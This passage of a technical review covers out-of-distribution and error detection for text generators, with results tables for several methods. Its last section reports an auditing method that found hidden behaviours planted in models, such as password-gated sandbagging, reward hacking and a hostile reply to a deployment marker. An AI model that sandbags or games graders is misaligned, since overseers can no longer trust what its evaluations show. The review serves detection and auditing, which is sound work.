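| Very long BBC article | (4, 0.5) | 16.25 | 16.02 | 0.23 |
| Chat transcript | (1, 3) | 10.00 | 1.56 | 8.44 |

The ordinary distance ranks the BBC article as less familiar than the chat. Both Gaussians are the same along the first dimension, so the subtraction removes it and ranks the two texts correctly.

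Ren and colleagues treat a negative difference as a sign of in-domain text and a positive one as a sign of OOD text, but zero isn't a safe threshold. In this example, an average BBC article has a distance of 2 to the domain and 1.06 to the background, so its score is 0.94 and a threshold of zero would flag it as OOD. Setting the threshold from held-out in-domain texts is better, as with the other detectors.

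For outputs, the in-domain Gaussian uses summaries written by people. The background Gaussian uses summaries the model generated for web pages, so it needs no human summaries. These generated summaries also contain the errors the model tends to make on unfamiliar pages, which increases the contrast between the two Gaussians.

The team also tried a logistic regression classifier that separates in-domain vectors from background vectors. As with softmax and the class Gaussians, a shared covariance would reduce $d_{\text{rel}}$ to a weighted sum of the activations, which is what logistic regression computes. With different covariances, $d_{\text{rel}}$ also depends on differences in spread.

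### Results on news and translation

Ren and colleagues used PEGASUS as the summariser, a Google model that represents each token with 1,024 numbers. It was fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They fitted each Gaussian to 10,000 examples. The near-OOD texts were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and from Newsroom, a dataset covering 38 publications. The far-OOD texts were Reddit stories and two sets of conversations, ForumSum and SAMSum.

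| AUROC | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input, classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output, perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
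| Output, relative | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output, classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The subtraction matters most for news from other publishers. Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model assigned higher probability to its own summaries of them than to its summaries of BBC articles. Averaging the perplexity over ten runs with parts of the network randomly switched off took ten times the computation but gave an AUROC of only 0.497.

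The classifier detected near-OOD news best, but it gave near-OOD and far-OOD texts similar scores. With the relative distance, other publishers' articles scored between BBC articles and conversations. Both methods had an advantage over the ordinary distance because they used web text as a stand-in for OOD data.

For translation, the team trained a small transformer from English to French on WMT15, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and used web sentences as the background. On eight of the nine test sets, the relative distance between inputs had an AUROC of 0.798 to 0.969, compared with 0.534 to 0.900 for the ordinary distance. Replacing the web sentences with sentences from C4 made little difference to the results.

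The exception was legal text, where the relative distance scored 0.389, below chance. Of the distinct words in the legal sentences, 48.8% occurred in the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out in-domain sentences. The model also translated the legal sentences better than any other set, so a detector that flagged them would have rejected its best translations. The average score on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure from 0 to 1, was 0.781 for legal text and 0.674 for held-out in-domain text.

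### Deciding when to withhold an output

Paid raters scored 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were about 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit and 1.9 for SAMSum. Rejecting every OOD article would discard many acceptable summaries from other news publishers. Ren and colleagues therefore propose selective generation, in which the system predicts the quality of each output and withholds it if the predicted quality is low.

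Perplexity is the obvious predictor of summary quality, because training directly lowers it. Kendall's rank correlation measures how well it matches raters' judgements. The correlation is the share of summary pairs that perplexity and the raters rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It was 0.256 for BBC articles and 0.068 for SAMSum. If there are no ties, this means that perplexity and the raters agreed on 62.8% of pairs for BBC articles and 53.4% for SAMSum, which is little better than the 50% expected by chance.

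With 100 summaries per dataset, a correlation of 0.07 in either direction can easily arise by chance. The fall from 0.256 to 0.068 is only about two standard errors, but the correlations for the two intermediate datasets, 0.186 and 0.081, fit the same trend. Perplexity stayed more useful in translation, where its correlation with BLEURT was 0.309 on held-out in-domain sentences and 0.222 on the Koran, the worst-translated set.

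Perplexity and the OOD score can miss different bad outputs, so Ren and colleagues combined them. They ranked all the outputs by each score and added the two percentile ranks:

$$q(x) = \text{PR}_{\text{perplexity}}(x) + \text{PR}_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The system adds each summary's percentile for perplexity to its percentile for the relative distance, and withholds the summaries with the highest totals. For example, a summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for the relative distance gets 110. Another version fits a linear regression to automatic quality scores for a tenth of the data.

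They measured the benefit by plotting the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share withheld. Suppose four summaries have qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, for an average of 0.55. Withholding the worst raises the average to 0.67, while withholding the best lowers it to 0.43. A larger area under this curve means the score removes bad outputs earlier. In the table, the first three columns of figures show correlations with the human ratings, with signs set so that higher is better.

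| Score | BBC | SAMSum | All four datasets | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.068 | 0.300 | 0.458 |
| Input, relative distance | 0.015 | 0.133 | 0.336 | 0.466 |
| Output, relative distance | 0.053 | 0.314 | 0.385 | 0.474 |
| Output, classifier | 0.199 | 0.026 | 0.213 | 0.441 |
| Perplexity + output distance | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.415 | 0.478 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.250 | 0.422 | 0.481 |

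Adding the ranks increased the area by about 4% over perplexity alone. For translation the gain was about 3%, from 0.627 to 0.647, slightly better than a separate network trained on human judgements of translations (0.644). These improvements are modest, but they require almost no extra computation. The classifier, which was best at detecting other publishers' articles, was the worst predictor of quality in the table.

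Much of the input distance's benefit comes from telling datasets apart. It correlates with summary quality across all four datasets because it separates out the Reddit stories and conversations, which the model summarises badly. Within BBC articles, it does not predict which summaries are good, so it is likely to be less useful to a company whose customers submit only one kind of text.

The combined score did catch the copyright notices. One of them was the summary of an article about a man who found a skull-shaped crisp. It was among the three CNN and Daily Mail summaries with the worst combined scores, and it received the lowest possible human rating.

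Later methods withhold only part of the output. *LEMON* (2026) formalises selective generation at the token level. After each new token, a monitor either passes it to the user or stops the answer there. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) makes doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. When both approaches used the same confidence score, the area under the curve of error against information kept was 0.523 for making claims vaguer and 0.715 for deleting them (lower is better). Both papers are closer to detecting factual errors than to OOD detection.

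### One Gaussian for several clusters

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue in *RAINPROOF* that a single Gaussian is a poor fit for a text generator's training data. A classifier's data can be modelled with one Gaussian per class, but a translation model's data may form several clusters with no labels to separate them. Suppose two equal-sized clusters have means of −5 and 5 and a variance of 1 each. A Gaussian fitted to both has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. A text at 0, far from both clusters, then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0, while a typical in-domain text at 5 has a squared distance of 25/26, or 0.96.

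Their evidence is two-dimensional plots of encoder vectors, which show several clusters. The objection should also apply to the in-domain part of the relative distance, but they compared their method only with the ordinary distance. Fitting several Gaussians would have tested the explanation more directly.

Their alternative uses only the model's output probabilities, so it also works when a provider hides the hidden vectors. RAINPROOF averages the model's next-token distributions over all steps to get one distribution $\bar p(x)$ per text, then finds the closest average among a set of in-domain texts $x_i$:

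$$d(x) = \min_i D_\alpha\big(\bar p(x_i)\,\|\,\bar p(x)\big), \qquad D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_v p_v^{\alpha}\, q_v^{1-\alpha}$$

The Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$ measures how much two distributions differ, and a small $\alpha$ gives more weight to improbable tokens. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens and $\alpha = 0.5$, suppose two in-domain texts have averages of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). A new text with (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is close to the first and scores 0.02, while a text halfway between them, at (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), scores 0.18. Unlike the single Gaussian's score, this one is higher for a text between two clusters than for a text near one of them.

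A second version needs no in-domain texts. It measures how far each step's distribution is from uniform and averages the results. The paper is inconsistent about what a high score means. The introduction treats it as a sign that a text is normal, but the method section flags texts with high scores. Anyone reusing the score should check its direction on their own model.

The tests used small open translation models and a chatbot for customer requests. For language shifts, the translation models received text in a related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. The tests for topic shifts used medical and parliamentary texts, among others.

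| AUROC | Language | Topic | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the output | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| MSP, averaged over steps | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Energy, averaged over steps | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| RAINPROOF, no in-domain texts | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| RAINPROOF, with in-domain texts | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

One of the two versions is always best, but a user would have to know which one to choose. The version with in-domain texts answers the objection about clusters most directly, but it does worse than Mahalanobis distance on language shifts and only slightly better on dialogue. The single Gaussian therefore looks like a real weakness, but not a severe one.

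Darrin and colleagues also measured how filtering changes the quality of the remaining translations, using thresholds that removed at most about 20% of in-domain sentences. They scored quality with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. In the language tests, average BLEU was 60.5 for input in the right language and 18.3 for input in the wrong one. The Spanish model sometimes copied Catalan sentences unchanged. Filtering with the second version of RAINPROOF raised the overall average from 50.1 to 61.6.

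Removing OOD texts could help much less in the topic tests, because the models translated them almost as well as the in-domain ones (43.3 against 46.9). The version of RAINPROOF that uses in-domain texts removed 63% of the OOD sentences, but these had the better translations, so the average score for the rest fell to 37.4. Plain likelihood, the weakest detector in the table, raised the overall average from 46.2 to 50.9, more than either version of RAINPROOF. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that the best detector can be a poor guide to quality.

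The method did less well on BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model prompted to translate into English. The OOD data was in German, which was not among the model's intended training languages. The version with in-domain texts had an AUROC of 0.71 and the other version had 0.58, compared with 0.66 for Mahalanobis distance.

### Learning which tokens to compare

All the distance scores so far average a text's token vectors before measuring distance. In February 2026, Hofmann and colleagues published AP-OOD, which replaces this average with attention pooling, a weighted average with learned weights. In their motivating example, each text has two tokens, and each token's vector has two numbers. In-domain texts have tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and OOD texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

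AP-OOD learns a set of vectors $w_1, \dots, w_M$. For each one, it computes the dot product with every token vector $z_t$, then averages these products with weights that favour the largest:

$$a_j(x) = \sum_t \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_s}}\; w_j^\top z_t$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a single learned vector $w = (1, 1)$, the example works out as follows.

| Text | Dot products | Weights | Pooled value |
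|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 2, −2 | 0.982, 0.018 | 1.93 |
| OOD | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The detector compares each pooled value with $\bar a_j$, the value it gets when it joins all the in-domain training texts into one long text:

$$d(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(a_j(x) - \bar a_j\big)^2$$

Here $\bar a$ is also 1.93, so the in-domain text scores 0 and the OOD text 3.72. If $\beta$ were 0, all the weights would be equal and both texts would score 0 again.

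The algorithm leaves the summariser or translator unchanged:

1. Compute the token vectors of the in-domain texts. The experiments used 100,000 texts.
2. Draw a random batch of 512 texts and compute each text's $a_j$. Use the tokens of the whole batch to compute a temporary $\bar a_j$.
3. Adjust the vectors $w_j$ to reduce the average of $d(x)$ minus $\sum_j \log \lVert w_j \rVert^2$. Repeat from step 2 for 1,000 steps.
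4. Compute the final $\bar a_j$ from all the training texts.
5. For a new text, compute $d(x)$ and compare it with a threshold.

The logarithm in step 3 prevents the useless solution in which every $w_j$ is zero. It also sets the scale of the weights. With $\beta = 0$ and one number per text, whose variance is $\sigma^2$, the quantity to minimise is $w^2\sigma^2 - \log w^2$, which is smallest at $w^2 = 1/\sigma^2$. Mahalanobis distance uses the same scaling.

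With more dimensions, Mahalanobis distance is still a special case of the formula, but training doesn't necessarily produce it. When Hofmann and colleagues set $\beta = 0$ for the summariser's inputs, the average AUROC was 0.841, compared with 0.884 for Mahalanobis distance, probably because the loss doesn't prevent several of the vectors from converging to the same low-variance direction.

The full version replaces each $w_j$ with a small group of vectors that share one set of weights. The main experiments used as many learned values as a covariance matrix has entries, so AP-OOD's advantage can't come from having more parameters.

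The team repeated Ren and colleagues' summarisation test without ForumSum, a dataset that has since been retracted. Deep SVDD, which appears in the table, is an older method that trains a network to map in-domain data close to a single point.

| | CNN/Daily Mail, AUROC | Newsroom, AUROC | Average AUROC, four datasets | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.884 | 39.7% |
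| Input, nearest neighbour | 0.543 | 0.738 | 0.804 | 60.6% |
| Input, Deep SVDD | 0.758 | 0.914 | 0.916 | 27.8% |
| Input, AP-OOD | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 4.7% |
| Output, perplexity | 0.417 | 0.529 | 0.638 | 63.2% |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.627 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 41.5% |
| Output, AP-OOD | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0.964 | 16.3% |

The improvement on CNN and the Daily Mail is very large, which suggests that averaging had hidden most of what distinguishes their articles from the BBC's. It's hard to say what AP-OOD detects, because when Hofmann and colleagues examined the most heavily weighted tokens, they couldn't trace a text's unfamiliarity to particular ones.

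The comparison is less clear for outputs because the reported results for Mahalanobis distance differ. Hofmann and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.627 on CNN and Daily Mail outputs, but Ren and colleagues had reported 0.944, about the same as AP-OOD's 0.935. One possible cause is that Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to human summaries, whereas Hofmann and colleagues' algorithm uses the model's own.

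AP-OOD's vectors are trained only on in-domain texts, but the team used OOD data to choose $\beta$ and the size of the groups, testing each setting on web pages from C4. The FPR95 on inputs ranged from 4.0% to 18.2% for $\beta$ between 0.25 and 2, and was 25.4% at a $\beta$ of about 0.03.

If web pages are also available for training, AP-OOD can treat $e^{-d(x)}$ as the probability that a text is in-domain and learn to keep it low for the web pages. With 10,000 of them, its FPR95 on inputs was 0.1%, compared with 1.0% for Ren and colleagues' classifier and 22.8% for the relative distance. The relative distance with the web pages did worse on inputs than AP-OOD without them, but better on outputs, where its FPR95 was 8.7%, compared with 16.3% for AP-OOD.

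OOD detection remains difficult in translation. Among methods trained without OOD data, AP-OOD had the lowest average FPR95, but it still accepted 75.3% of OOD sentences when scoring inputs and 70.4% when scoring outputs. Perplexity was second on outputs, at 77.1%. Hofmann and colleagues say perplexity does better in translation than in summarisation because a source sentence has few correct translations, whereas an article has many good summaries, so a summariser can be uncertain about the wording even when the article is ordinary.

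How well perplexity detects out-of-domain text also depends heavily on the particular translation model. On texts about computing, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.343 in Ren and colleagues' experiments and 0.913 in Hofmann and colleagues', although both teams trained the same type of transformer on the same data. Part of the reason may be that Ren's team trained for 2 million steps and Hofmann's for 100,000.

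AP-OOD was also tested on one decoder-only model, Pythia-160M, a small text generator. The in-domain data were the model's own pretraining corpus, and the OOD texts included tweets, clinical notes and company reports. AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 0.867, against 0.776 for perplexity and 0.678 for Mahalanobis distance, but it still accepted 55.8% of the OOD texts. Hofmann and colleagues leave larger models to future work, partly because the training data of such models are often secret and so broad that texts clearly outside them are hard to find.

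## Detecting wrong answers, harmful requests and hidden behaviour

An OOD score measures how much a text differs from the in-domain data. It doesn't measure whether the model's answer is right or whether a request is harmful. A bank's chatbot may correctly answer an out-of-domain question about the capital of France but quote the wrong fee for an ordinary transfer.

Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 in-domain questions and 60 of 100 OOD questions. A perfect OOD detector gives every OOD question the same high score and every in-domain question the same low score. Of the 60 wrong answers, 40 are to OOD questions, but so are 60 of the 140 right answers. Counting ties as half, the detector's AUROC for finding wrong answers is only 0.62.

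Researchers have nevertheless adapted OOD scores to find errors, harmful requests and hidden behaviour, mostly by changing what counts as familiar.

### Distance from correct answers

Models sometimes produce fluent text that is false or unsupported, called hallucination. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tried to detect it in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with Mahalanobis distance. They evaluated the method on selective generation, in which a system withholds its most doubtful outputs. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 when outputs are withheld in random order and 1 when the order is perfect. With one averaged vector per output, the distance scored close to or below 0 on most of the eleven datasets.

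They computed a distance for every generated token and averaged the distances instead of the vectors, so unusual tokens can no longer cancel each other out. They also fitted the Gaussian only to tokens from answers that met a correctness standard, and this selection raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets. The score now measures distance from the model's correct answers, so fitting it requires graded answers.

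The best layer was usually in the middle of the network. The full method trains a linear regression on the relative distances from all layers, so it doesn't need to choose one. The regression can also take the probability of the whole answer as an input. The table shows rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B. For the last column, the training data were 400 examples from each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Answer probability | Distances | Both | Both, trained on other datasets |
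|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | – |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | – |
| SciQ, science questions | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.122 |

On MMLU, the distances and the answer probability catch different errors, so combining them helps a lot. On TriviaQA, the distances add almost nothing to the probability. On TruthfulQA, a regression that combined the two but was trained on other datasets did worse than the answer probability alone, so the error detector itself can fail out of domain. Another way of combining them transferred better, scoring 0.283 on TruthfulQA and 0.770 on MMLU.

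The combined methods add 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer. Methods that sample several answers and compare them add 315% to 700%.

### Next-token prediction as classification

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, avoid graded answers by treating each generated token as a classification, with one class per vocabulary entry. A classifier has to choose a known class even when the input belongs to an unknown one, and they compare this forced choice to a hallucination. In their tests, they count any incorrect answer as a hallucination.

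They adapted two scores from image recognition. Let $h$ be the last hidden vector, $\mu$ the average such vector in training, $w_c$ the output weights for token $c$, and $\hat c$ the token with the highest logit. The first score, NCI, measures how closely the hidden vector points towards the top token's weights. With a minus sign, so that higher means less certain, it is

$$d_{\text{NCI}}(h) = -\frac{w_{\hat c}\cdot(h-\mu)}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}$$

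The second, fDBD, estimates how far $h$ would have to move before another token won. It averages this distance over a set $K$ of $k$ alternatives with logits $z_c$:

$$d_{\text{fDBD}}(h) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c\in K}\frac{z_{\hat c}-z_c}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert\,\lVert h-\mu\rVert}$$

Suppose the top token's logit is 2 higher than a rival's. To make the logits equal, $h$ has to move by at least 0.5 if the two tokens' weight vectors are 4 apart, and by at least 2 if they are 1 apart. Softmax gives the same probabilities in both cases, but fDBD scores the second prediction as more certain.

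The scores needed three modifications for language models:

- **The training average:** Nobody outside the developer can usually compute $\mu$, because the training data are secret or too large. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary, which they calculate from the output weights.
- **The vocabulary:** Most of the hundreds of thousands of tokens are implausible at any given step, so fDBD can use only the $k$ most likely alternatives.
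- **The sequence:** An answer has many tokens, so the detector averages the score over all of them.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the output layer has no added constants, and the replacement for $\mu$ is the origin. NCI then equals the negative of the top logit divided by the length of $h$. Llama's final normalisation limits how much that length varies, so the plain top logit might work nearly as well, though Liu and colleagues did not test it.

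The models wrote out their reasoning before answering commonsense questions (CSQA), school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra problems (AQuA). The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. SelfCheckGPT compares several sampled answers (three in this test), and fDBD uses the whole vocabulary.

| Score | Llama 3.2 3B, CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen 2.5 7B, CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
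|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |

Both scores beat perplexity everywhere in the table, by up to 10 points. The smaller gaps on AQuA could be due to chance, since it has only 254 questions. On the larger Qwen3 32B, fDBD still beat perplexity on all three tasks, but NCI fell slightly behind it on GSM8K (0.758 against 0.769).

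Restricting fDBD to the 1,000 most likely alternatives raised its AUROC on CSQA from 0.682 to 0.692. Using only the most likely alternative gave 0.686, so most of the useful information comes from comparing the top two tokens. Random sampling of tokens, which can select a token other than the top one, barely changed either score.

Both scores measure uncertainty about the next token, so they can miss an error the model makes confidently. Neither compares the question with in-domain data. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit such errors, NCI reached 0.682 and fDBD 0.678, compared with 0.638 for perplexity. Liu and colleagues report that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long.

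Another score that needs only one pass through the model looks at how the token vectors of a text spread out. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, arrange a text's hidden vectors in a matrix and count the singular values $\sigma_i$ that are not much smaller than the largest:

$$D_\tau(x) = \#\{i : \sigma_1/\sigma_i \le \tau\}$$

If the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 1 and $\tau$ is 4, the score is 3. The idea is that a false claim activates extra directions if the model also represents evidence against it. Using the best layer for each model, the AUROC was between 0.573 and 0.670 for three models on two benchmarks. Raimondi and colleagues call the score a risk signal, not a test of truth. They note that long or complex texts can also raise it, but they did not compare texts of equal length.

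### What hidden states add to the output

Perplexity is a weak baseline because a company can also use the wording of the question and answer, and the agreement between repeated answers. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) examines how much hidden states improve a detector that already uses all of these signals.

Five logistic regressions were each trained on one kind of information: the chosen answer, its surface form, its text, the question, or the token scores and repeated answers. Another logistic regression combined their predictions. The change in AUROC was then measured after adding a sixth prediction, based on hidden states from a layer about 70% of the way through the network.

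In the recall task, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had to give the catalogue number of a cyberattack technique or software weakness. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained a number that doesn't exist in the catalogues, so a real number for the wrong entry counted as correct. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Model and task | Output information | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
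|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Qwen, recall, improved hidden-state predictor | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Llama, multiple choice, with full response text | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

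Hidden states alone gave their strongest results on the recall task, but adding them to the output information helped least there. This can happen when both sources detect the same errors. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers, of which the output information detects eight and the hidden states detect seven. If those seven are among the eight, adding the hidden states detects no further errors. If they include the two that the output information missed, the combination detects all ten.

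There was also little room for improvement on recall, so the smaller gain there was not necessarily less useful. Qwen's output-based detector was only 0.011 short of a perfect AUROC, and a gain of 0.004 removed almost 40% of that shortfall. The gain of 0.039 on Llama's multiple-choice questions removed about 17% of the shortfall there.

The recall baseline was probably so strong because it could learn which catalogue numbers were fake. The number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, and in the main experiment the same numbers could appear in both training and test data. New fake numbers might be harder to detect.

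When Li and colleagues also removed the token scores and repeated answers from the baseline, the gain from hidden states rose, but the combined detector got worse. A weak baseline therefore makes hidden states look more valuable than they are. The gains reported for NCI, fDBD and D-Score may also be overstated, since these methods were compared with individual output scores and not with a strong combination. Hidden states may still need less compute, since they don't require repeated answers.

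### Harmful requests as unfamiliar requests

Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful text. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a detector called T3 only to safe requests, and T3 flags anything unusual. Its main tests used about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations.

T3 does not use the chatbot's own activations. Three separate sentence encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, each turn a request into a vector of length 1. T3 draws a ball around each safe reference prompt that reaches its $k$-th nearest reference prompt. It also draws a ball around each new request, reaching its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new requests. It then computes four statistics per encoder:

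- **Precision** is 1 if the request lies inside any reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** is the number of reference balls that contain the request, divided by $k$ times the number of reference prompts.
- **Recall** is the share of reference prompts inside the request's own ball.
- **Coverage** is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

The detector learns the usual pattern of the resulting twelve numbers for safe prompts, with either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class SVM.

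A request's recall and coverage depend on which other requests are in the same batch. Suppose $k = 2$ and a harmful request lies at 10 on a line, while the safe reference prompts lie between 0 and 5. If the batch also contains two similar harmful requests at 9.9 and 10.1, the ball around the request at 10 has a radius of 0.1 and contains no reference prompts. If the other requests are instead ordinary ones at 1 and 3, the radius is 9 and the ball contains most of the reference prompts.

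This matters because these two statistics account for much of T3's performance. In one set of tests, the false-alarm rate was about 20% to 35% with precision and density alone, and about 1% to 2% with all four statistics. Ganguly and colleagues do not report how the results change when harmful requests are rare, as they are in most services.

The next table shows the share of safe requests wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. This is FPR95 with the two classes swapped. The last column gives the lowest rate among the other tools in the same test.

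| Harmful texts | T3, one-class SVM | T3, Gaussians | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive tweets | 2.0% | 2.5% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson, hate speech | 3.5% | 3.7% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 17.2% | 20.8% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench, harmful instructions | 17.3% | 15.8% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench, harmful instructions | 58.5% | 67.0% | 36.0% (Llama Guard) |
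| BeaverTails, harmful questions | 87.6% | 78.5% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| WildGuardMix, mixed requests | 36.6% | 38.1% | 59.9% (CIDER) |
| OR-Bench, toxic requests | 25.2% | 22.2% | 14.8% (Llama Guard) |

T3 does extremely well on offensive tweets, but its success may have little to do with harm. The safe examples are mostly instructions to an assistant, so a detector could separate them from tweets by style alone. The test lacks a useful control, harmless tweets. On BeaverTails, where the harmful texts look more like ordinary requests, T3 flagged most of the safe examples.

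In a test on hh-rlhf, Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected chatbot responses, both kinds of response come from the same source. T3 fitted to the preferred responses could not detect the rejected ones (AUROC about 0.5), and neither could the other methods. Ganguly and colleagues explain that even the preferred responses contain profanity and that the two kinds often differ by only a few words.

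OR-Bench is the most relevant test of false alarms, because its safe prompts resemble harmful ones. T3 wrongly flagged between a fifth and a quarter of them. For this test, T3 was refitted to 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench, so the result doesn't show how often a detector fitted to general instructions would flag such prompts.

T3 is fast enough for live use. Checking the output after every 20 words increased generation time by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

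### Imitating a suspect model

A model can also behave normally on almost every input but differently under one narrow condition. For example, it may deliberately answer badly in tests of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. An auditor who doesn't know the condition can't test for it directly.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with an imitation. They start from a public model they assume to be clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, without labels. The training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to match the suspect's activations in every layer $\ell$:

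$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x_i;\theta)-h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The imitation learns how the suspect processes ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the hidden condition, so it has no examples from which to learn the hidden behaviour. The score for a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models at the prompt's last token, for example the cosine distance added up over the layers:

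$$d(x)=\sum_\ell\left(1-\frac{h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)\cdot h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)}{\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\rVert}\right)$$

This resembles the likelihood ratio between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but it compares activations and trains the reference model specifically for the comparison.

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The auditors' prompts did not need to contain that exact condition. Across 518 groups of ten prompts, the average cosine distance was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. The group about Harry Potter in general scored six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor could guess the topic by reading the highest-scoring prompts.

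Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups for twelve suspects. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the prompts without knowing about any hidden behaviour, and later rated how relevant each group was to each suspect. The ranking measure, nDCG, is 1 if the most relevant groups come first. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 0.5 when that group ranks third and 0.15 when it ranks hundredth.

| Suspect's behaviour | nDCG, cosine score | nDCG, random order |
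|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter condition | 0.776 | 0.181 |
| Slanted policy advice for federal employees | 0.618 | 0.306 |
| Hostile reply to a deployment marker | 0.396 | 0.166 |
| Sandbagging, Gemma 2 | 0.868 | 0.172 |
| Reward hacking, OLMo 3 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Political censorship, Qwen 2.5 | 0.304 | 0.158 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek 7B | 0.217 | 0.158 |

The perfect result for reward hacking (gaming the grading of a task) depends on only one relevant group, which was about automated grading. The OLMo model's later training had concentrated almost entirely on such tasks, so the method may have detected the training topic rather than a hidden tendency to cheat. The sandbagging result is easier to interpret because the Gemma model answered multiple-choice questions badly unless a password was present, and the group of multiple-choice questions stood out clearly.

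Censorship was much harder to detect. For DeepSeek, no relevant group ranked in the top ten. Even a clear difference would not show that anyone had installed the behaviour deliberately, because ordinary training also changes how a model handles sensitive topics.

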